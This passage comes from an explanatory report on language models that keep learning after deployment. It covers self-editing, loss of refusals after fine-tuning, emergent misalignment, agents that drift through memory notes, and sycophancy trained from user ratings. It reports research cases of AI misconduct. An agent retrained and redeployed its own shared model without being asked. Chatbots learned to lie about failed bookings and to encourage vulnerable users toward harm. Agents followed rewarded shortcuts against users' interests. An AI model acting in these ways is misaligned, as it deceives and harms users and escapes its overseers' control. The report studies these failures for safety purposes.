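In a second series, the researchers' software tested each edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best of these simply added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. It raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space.

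Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair damage. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, which cut its accuracy from 58.5% to zero, and told the original model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. The original found the damaged matrix by looking for unusually large weights and limited their size, which brought accuracy back to 33%. It had also limited weights in 19 healthy matrices, and those extra edits did harm, because accuracy reached 55% when the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix. Although the model had tested its full repair only on written mathematics, the repair also raised accuracy across six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the undamaged model's level.

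An edit of this kind is a short program that a person can read and reverse, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody can see what a model has learned. But the edit still needs testing, because someone who reads "add 0.5 to this setting in every layer" can't tell how the model will respond to a question about a stolen card.

The experiment also differs from learning in service. The model worked on practice problems with known answers and had no users. Every session started from the original weights, so the model never built one edit on top of another. Much of the gain came from finishing answers it could already work out, which is useful but isn't new knowledge. Results also depended on model size. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits, and the 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after they broke it in tests. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy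 from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues hope that deployed models will one day improve themselves between tasks, but they want every new version to undergo safety and performance tests, and a person to confirm it, before anyone uses it. Under those conditions, self-editing would be a new way to prepare a tested release.

### What the leading laboratories sell

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described a language model as something developers train once and then freeze. Composer comes closer to learning continuously from use than most products do, but it is a specialist coding model and its weights stay fixed between releases. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude adapt to individual users mainly through memory.

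Another obstacle to learning indefinitely, which Sutton's own research has shown, is that a network can become worse at learning. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of image apart. With standard methods, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network. They measured accuracy on each task just after the network had trained on it, so forgetting can't explain the drop. They largely restored the network's ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small number of its least-used units. The networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the size of the effect may differ. A developer that regularly starts again with a newly trained model may never have this problem, but one that hoped to improve the same weights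 for years would have to solve it.

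## Whether ordinary customer data causes unintended changes

Researchers have known since 2023 that training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. A bank that trains an adapter on its clerks' corrections to improve an assistant's answers about stolen cards could unintentionally make the assistant more willing to explain how to clone a card.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models of the time on public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests on subjects such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows how often a reply got the worst score.

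| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

One pass through the data was enough to cause the damage. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made it worse, so a customer's settings matter as well as its data. Both models are now obsolete, so if the fault lay in them rather than in fine-tuning itself, the result would be mainly of historical interest.

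### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights only to lower its error on the new examples. Its refusals depend on the same weights as its other behavior, so the model can forget them like any other skill.

Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the bank's examples, and g_safe the gradient of the error on a set of harmful requests with correct refusals. A training step of size η on the bank's examples changes the error on refusals by approximately

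−η (g_new · g_safe)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a model with only two weights, suppose g_new = (3, 1) and g_safe = (−2, 1). The product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the error on refusals by about 0.05. The bank wouldn't notice, because the error on its own examples is falling and none of them contains a harmful request.

The two gradients need not conflict, but Qi and colleagues suggest that they often do because being helpful is in tension with avoiding harm. A collection of helpful answers contains examples only of being helpful. The clerks' corrections would have the same slant, since a corrected draft is still an answer. Later work by Xiangyu Qi and others found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, where a refusal begins. A small change in how the model starts its replies may therefore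 undo much of that training.

### Remedies and what they cost

In one test, adding refusals to training data that lacked them only partly solved the problem. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, which reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, got much better results by treating refusal as an old skill that the model must not forget. They first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. They then trained adapters for it on school maths problems, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or programming tasks, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with continual-learning methods. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful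 requests that drew an unsafe answer, and the second is the score on the new task.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |

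A-GEM acts directly on the conflict between gradients. Whenever g_new · g_safe is negative, it replaces g_new with

g_new − [(g_new · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

In the two-weight example, ‖g_safe‖² is 5, so the new gradient is (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). Its dot product with g_safe is zero, so the step leaves the error on refusals roughly unchanged. DER instead stores a few hundred harmful requests and the safe model's raw outputs for them, and penalises the new model for departing from those outputs. EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for refusals, and uses no stored examples during fine-tuning. It protected refusals poorly in the maths run and more than halved the programming score.

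The better methods also have drawbacks. On maths, DER lost 2.8 points out of 24.8, or about one right answer in nine. It can also make a model too cautious, which would frustrate users such as a bank's fraud team, who have to ask how thieves clone cards. In separate runs where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the DER model trained on maths refused 14.4% of safe questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

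The film reviews did far less damage than the maths problems, although both sets had 5,000 examples. This may be because the reviews teach the model to give a single label, while the maths problems teach it to start a long answer. If so, an adapter that sorts the bank's messages by topic is less risky than one that writes replies.

Customers rarely train only once. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on several subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score is the average of the model's refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so a score of 43.6 doesn't mean the model refuses 43.6% of harmful requests.

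| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Their remedy, SafeAnchor, finds the directions in the adapter's weights that refusals depend on most, and removes most of the part of each update that lies along them. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. After the first three subjects, the model scored 61.4 on the new tasks, compared with 62.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. The filtering made each training step take about 18% longer. Results were similar on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with ordinary fine-tuning but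 only to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

Even the best remedy lost about two points per subject. A bank that adds each quarter's corrections to last quarter's adapter could accumulate such losses. It could avoid some of them by training a new adapter from the developer's original model each time. A customer that uploads examples to a fine-tuning service usually can't change the training method, so the provider has to apply the remedy.

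### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals is more likely to help someone who asks for something harmful. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, in which a model produced harmful ideas in response to innocent questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over people or gave dangerous advice. They named this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked because they had produced interesting results, and about 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

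This behavior did not appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause, and it seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples was deceiving the user.

The leading explanation is that a model already knows how to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. It can fit thousands of examples of secretly bad code by acting more like a malicious character in general, which affects its answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a "persona subspace", a set of directions in the model's internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the internal activity in similar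 directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. It also found that the activity before fine-tuning helped predict how badly the model would later answer a particular question.

How easily the effect appears depends on the model and the data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport, and found that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers to questions outside those subjects were misaligned, respectively. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it less common in other models. They trained 12 open models twice each on insecure code and twice on secure code. Two of the 12 were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

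Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest effect, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of about 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's service didn't allow them to stop GPT-4o partway, so they cut the size of its training steps to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

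Their conclusion that the problem is avoidable is too strong if applied to all kinds of data. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, every one became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of what it had learned without the misalignment. This is partly to be expected, because a model that has learned to give reckless advice will do badly on questions about safety. Early stopping may also hide a tendency without removing it. Hostile prompts produced about as much misalignment in the early-stopped version of one large model, Qwen3-235B, as in the fully trained one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also gives less reason for optimism. It tested different training schedules and found no strong run in which a model fitted the flawed data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

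The main reassurance for an ordinary business is that these data sets consisted entirely of bad examples. A bank's corrections are mostly attempts to be right, and a few mistaken fees among them are very different from thousands of concealed security holes. The experiments with secure code are closer to the bank's case, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw a smaller loss of alignment there.

A company's records can still be bad in a consistent way even if no one meant to teach misconduct. If a bank trained an adapter on years of sales letters that played down the risks of an investment, its data would resemble the financial advice that produced the 34.5% rate. The clerks who wrote those letters might have thought they were normal. So a filter for only offensive or illegal content could miss a business's most worrying data.

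### Memory, tools and workflows around a frozen model

A bank can avoid all of these effects by leaving the model's weights unchanged and letting the assistant keep notes instead. But the notes can change the assistant's behavior more than the bank intends, because whether the assistant refuses a request depends partly on the surrounding text.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes in agents that revise themselves as they work. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the other 25%.

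In a second experiment, they wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a shortcut had earned good feedback. In the medical example, the shortcut was reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories.

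The researchers had built a misleading pattern into each history, so these rates measure the effect of such a memory, not how often an agent would acquire one by itself. They also ran a service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until between the 50th and 60th conversations, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. After that it offered refunds far too readily. Damage from training on self-generated data, by contrast, built up gradually over 200 steps. A bank that watches for a slow decline could therefore miss a sudden fault caused by one bad note, though it could also remove that fault by deleting the note.

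Shao and colleagues added an instruction that memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself. This reduced the coding agent's harmful output from 20.6% to 13.1%, and the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. The precaution is easy to add, but it doesn't restore the original behaviour.

Personal profiles can also make a model more agreeable. In 2025 Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without that background. Agreement generally rose, especially when the model received a summary of the user, which increased it by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were artificial and had nothing to do with the user. The amount of text in the context may therefore matter as well as the information it contains about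 the user. A more agreeable assistant would be worse for a clerk who has a firm but mistaken view of the fee policy.

Agents can also carry mistakes forward in the tools they write. In 25 tests by Shao and colleagues, an agent did a harmless task that might lead it to write a small program, then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to strip names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which together can identify a patient.

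Even a change to an agent's workflow can have this effect. Shao and colleagues let software redesign a workflow over 20 rounds to improve the agent's scores on programming problems. The winning design seemed harmless: it generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. Harmful output rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, and adding a safety instruction at that step reduced it only to 77.5%.

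### Agents that retrain their own model

A frozen model stays frozen only if nobody retrains it, and some agents can now retrain models themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company published in September 2026, describes a system in which one open-weight model ran both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem. The agent had access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. Although nobody had told it to train anything, it fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version in its place.

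Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a learned refusal, and could store sensitive information that the model later repeated. These changes reached every service and agent that used the same weights. The refusal was a single learned behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that routine maintenance removes refusals in general.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it without any hint, but they completed the whole update less reliably. This isn't a problem for a bank that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, because its agents can't access the weights, but it is for one that switched to an open model to keep control of its adapter, unless the bank denies its agents permission to replace the model.

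### From the laboratory to a working bank

In several of these experiments, harmless data caused unintended changes in behaviour. This data included general instructions, maths problems and notes on fixing ordinary software bugs. The work on emergent misalignment used flawed data, and the short histories given to agents contained a deliberately misleading pattern, so both are weaker evidence about ordinary customers. None of the experiments shows how often such changes happen to paying customers. Alssum and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used models with 7 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the ones most businesses rent. Larger models may be less likely to stop refusing requests they should refuse, but the evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that size can also make unintended changes worse. Providers may also screen customers' data and test tuned models before release, safeguards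 that the experiments on small open models did not include.

The tests also measure only part of what a customer cares about. Few bank clerks ask for malware, so a drop in refusals might do little harm inside the bank but a great deal in a public chatbot. The bank would want to know whether its adapter made the model more likely to reveal account details to a persuasive caller, which a general list of harmful requests may not cover.

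Waiting for incidents is a poor way to find out whether customer data has weakened a model. If one request in 100,000 is seriously harmful, a bank that requests 1,000 drafts a week will make a seriously harmful request about once every two years. It could use a badly weakened assistant for a long time without receiving a complaint.

Providers of fine-tuning services could settle much of the question with data they already have. They could put the same questions to the original model and a random sample of customers' tuned models, then publish how many tuned models had stopped refusing requests that the original refuses or had become less truthful. Microsoft's hundreds of customers with tuned models would be a good place to start. If none of 300 randomly chosen models had become markedly worse in either way, the true share would very probably be below 1%, and the laboratory results would seem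 to be a poor predictor of what happens in practice. If 30 had, customers would have good reason to insist on something like A-GEM or DER as standard. For the results to be informative, providers would have to record the type of data, the training settings and the number of earlier rounds, since all three changed the outcome in experiments. They would also need to exclude deliberately planted data.

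Memory needs a different comparison because it changes daily and differs between users. With users' consent, a provider could switch memory off for a random share of questions, then have independent judges compare the replies without knowing which ones used memory. Users' own ratings would be unreliable because people may prefer the more agreeable answer. Running the comparison on accounts of different ages would show whether memory's effect grows as notes accumulate.

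## Whether user approval is a safe signal to learn from

A system that learns from use needs some measure of which replies were good. The cheapest is user approval, meaning whether people rate a reply well, keep using the product or accept what it suggests. It comes from the people the product is for rather than from paid annotators, who follow a developer's guidelines. Approval also suits the business, because people who like a product's replies tend to keep using it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that among new users of Meta's AI chatbot, a share of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

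Each kind of approval can be a poor guide to what serves the user, even if nobody organises false ratings. A clerk who gives a friendly draft a thumbs-up is judging how it reads, and the fee in it may still be wrong. A clerk who sends a draft unchanged may have been too busy to edit it. One who sends the assistant five more messages may find it useful or still be trying to get a clear answer.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) found similar problems with Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question but a thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the predictor rewarded flattery.

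### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each reply for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and newer data.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It weighed the good results against the testers' doubts and released the update.

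The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

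OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only this data, so how much it contributed is unknown.

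OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. It had said in its first account that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Separate training and testing didn't prevent the fault in this release, although keeping the old version made the release quick to reverse. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because the trial measured approval, which the training had rewarded.

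### Why an average can conceal harm

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether they should gamble with their savings, and 2% of them are vulnerable. Honest answers please 60% of all users. Encouragement pleases 90% of the vulnerable users but only 10% of the rest.

| What the chatbot does | Approval among the vulnerable 2% | Approval among the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
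| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Encouraging everyone would be a disaster for the ratings, and training would soon discourage it. But if the chatbot can tell who is vulnerable, encouraging only them gets the best score. If v is the vulnerable share of users, the gain over honesty is

v × (0.90 − 0.60)

With v = 0.02, this is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The gain is positive for any v above zero, so a smaller vulnerable group means fewer people are harmed but doesn't remove the incentive.

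A developer that watched only overall approval would see a slight improvement. It would need about 50,000 ratings of each version just for the difference to equal the margin of error. Breaking approval down by group could mislead the developer further, because approval among vulnerable users would have risen from 60% to 90%. To find the problem, the developer has to measure harm separately from approval.

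### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such a strategy. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations until ratings stopped rising.

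In the first runs, every simulated user was open to this kind of exploitation.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling, drug use or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with bookings | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
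| Advice on whether to try something risky | The user going ahead and having a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable and gave the chatbot a short background note on each user. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users while still giving the others suitable advice.

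The chatbot learned to identify vulnerable users even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. In follow-up runs where half the users were vulnerable, it used favourite colour when that was the only difference in the notes. When the notes didn't differ, it learned to identify vulnerable users from the conversation, though less accurately. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

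Two obvious remedies sometimes made matters worse. One was to mix in examples from standard safety training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harm in the therapy setting hardly fell, though the model scored better on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The examples probably taught it to behave well on prompts like those in the tests, while the ratings still rewarded encouragement in therapy. The tests were poor at detecting this harm anyway. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

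The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge model often missed these nudges, and they would be harder for a user to detect than a lie about a ticket. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that it missed.

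The simulated users limit what the study can prove. The researchers decided who was vulnerable and what those users would reward. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers designed risky choices to lead to good experiences. Training also relied mainly on ratings, whereas OpenAI combined them with other signals. The study therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but it does not measure how often this happens in real products. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in other models with up to 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues point out that an experiment on real vulnerable people would raise ethical problems. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real people that its wrong answers were right.

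### Evidence from real users

Real people tend to approve of flattering replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Those who got endorsement became more certain that they had been right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The journal version, Cheng and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

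Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They identified those that could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect the user's own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Approval may therefore reflect only the harm that users notice. The evidence is observational, so it doesn't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

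Han and colleagues trained a model to earn heart reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised it by 28%. Only about one message in 1,000 originally got a heart, so the larger gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on expert annotators' judgements, fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

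People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the more heavily trained version began ending conversations for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

The same hearts were more useful for checking models than for training them. Han and colleagues built a predictor of heart reactions and applied it to 10 versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in real reactions. Meta could therefore use it before a release to spot a version that users would like less, though the predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

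Nie and colleagues report better results from repeated training on real use. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch increased engagement in week-long trials. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, and users' reactions only helped select training examples. Engagement was the goal for this product, so the gains don't show that people were better off.

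Written feedback may be a better training signal than ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, including users' comments on earlier replies, and the models outperformed strong baselines on reasoning and other tasks. A comment such as "the bank waives the fee after a theft" shows the developer what to change, while a thumbs-down shows only that someone was unhappy. The experiments used a fixed set of data, so they don't show what would happen if a model kept learning from its own users.

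### Learning from delayed outcomes

A developer could wait to ask for a rating until people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared shopping assistants trained in two ways. Some learned from ratings given right after the conversation. Others learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the result of the purchase, so the rating could reflect whether the product met the shopper's needs. In simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but shoppers made worse choices. One assistant claimed that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't.

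The researchers then ran a study with 200 people. In the table, usefulness is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest one that does.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
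| Average usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer that saw only the first row would have found almost no difference between the assistants. But this was an easy case because each shopper had a specific requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. A bank may not hear about a wrong fee for weeks, and an account holder may then leave for some other reason.

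Less evidence comes from everyday use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's reply and asks again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in a reply changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked other sources. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the extension asked about six qualities, so it could easily be due to chance.

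A delayed rating still measures user approval. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so a developer that rewards long-term satisfaction or repeat visits could end up rewarding flattery too. Users who never discover that a belief is false also have no reason to lower their rating.

### Checking results and asking experts

When a reply has a right answer, a developer can check it without asking anyone's opinion. Software could compare the fee in a clerk's draft with the bank's price list, and checking the airline's records would expose a false claim that a ticket exists. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from a program that checks proofs, so its training signal didn't depend on anyone's approval. The developer still has to score every kind of failure. Cursor found that Composer issued invalid commands, which weren't scored, on tasks it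 would probably fail. Many qualities, such as whether a reply to an upset account holder is kind, have no such check.

Expert reviewers can judge some of these qualities, and they noticed something odd about GPT-4o even though its metrics looked good. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can with a user.

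Experts also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of replies, then trained models to predict which reply people would prefer. Training hardly improved the predictions when they were scored against one randomly chosen annotator's verdict, but it raised accuracy from about 67% to 71% or more on pairs where all three agreed. A developer that uses only one reviewer per reply may therefore miss a real improvement.

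A carefully trained reward model does not guarantee protection either. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were about as likely to encourage such deference as replies picked without the reward model.

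Reviewers can read only a tiny share of conversations, and ratings can help them choose which ones to read. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But reviewers who read only the complaints will miss people who are happy with bad advice, so they should also read well-rated conversations about money, health and relationships.

### Limiting how hard a model pursues approval

Developers can also keep approval as a signal but limit its effect. A common method is to train for

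average reward − β × D

where D measures how far the new model's replies have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how much that movement costs. In the gambling example, encouragement raises approval among vulnerable users by 0.30. If β is 0.1, the change is worthwhile as long as D for those conversations is below 3. A larger β could prevent it, but would also prevent any good change that brought the same gain for the same movement.

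The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model failed in its live trial, where engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. On users' conversations, their reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but on internal conversations it did so in only 43.7%. The model had learned to raise its reward-model score rather than to satisfy users. The team now aims for a rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions did better, though the team had also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators.

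Such a limit works best against changes that affect many conversations. It would probably miss the chatbot that encourages only vulnerable gamblers, because that chatbot's overall approval is 0.6 points higher than an honest chatbot's.

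## Whether outsiders can steer a system that learns

Even honest ratings can mislead a system. Some people will also send it data to change its behaviour, which security researchers call poisoning. Any system that learns from what it receives gives each sender some influence over its later answers, which often go to other people. A fraudster might want a bank's assistant to skip an identity check, while a card company might only want it to recommend the company's cards.

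How far this influence reaches depends on where the system stores what it learns. Suppose an account holder sends the bank a letter with hidden text that misleads the assistant about replacement fees. If the assistant saves nothing after the session, one draft is wrong and the clerk may catch it. If it saves the false rule in that clerk's memory, the clerk's later drafts about stolen cards could be wrong too. If all the clerks share the memory, write 50 such drafts a week and don't notice the error for ten weeks, 500 drafts could be wrong. If the developer trains the shared weights on the letter, the false rule could reach other banks, although it would first have to get past the developer's filters.

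### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American and to learn from its conversations. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, and Microsoft took it offline. Ingram (2016) quotes the company's first explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

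Microsoft later blamed Tay's offensive tweets on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". But many of the worst tweets appeared because users had told Tay to repeat a phrase, which a program can do without learning anything. According to PCWorld, Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked, and many people believed that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. Tay also posted offensive replies that nobody had dictated, including a denial of the Holocaust, but these could have come from its original training data. The case shows that strangers may attack a public chatbot within hours of its release, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they can teach it.

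### False knowledge planted through ratings

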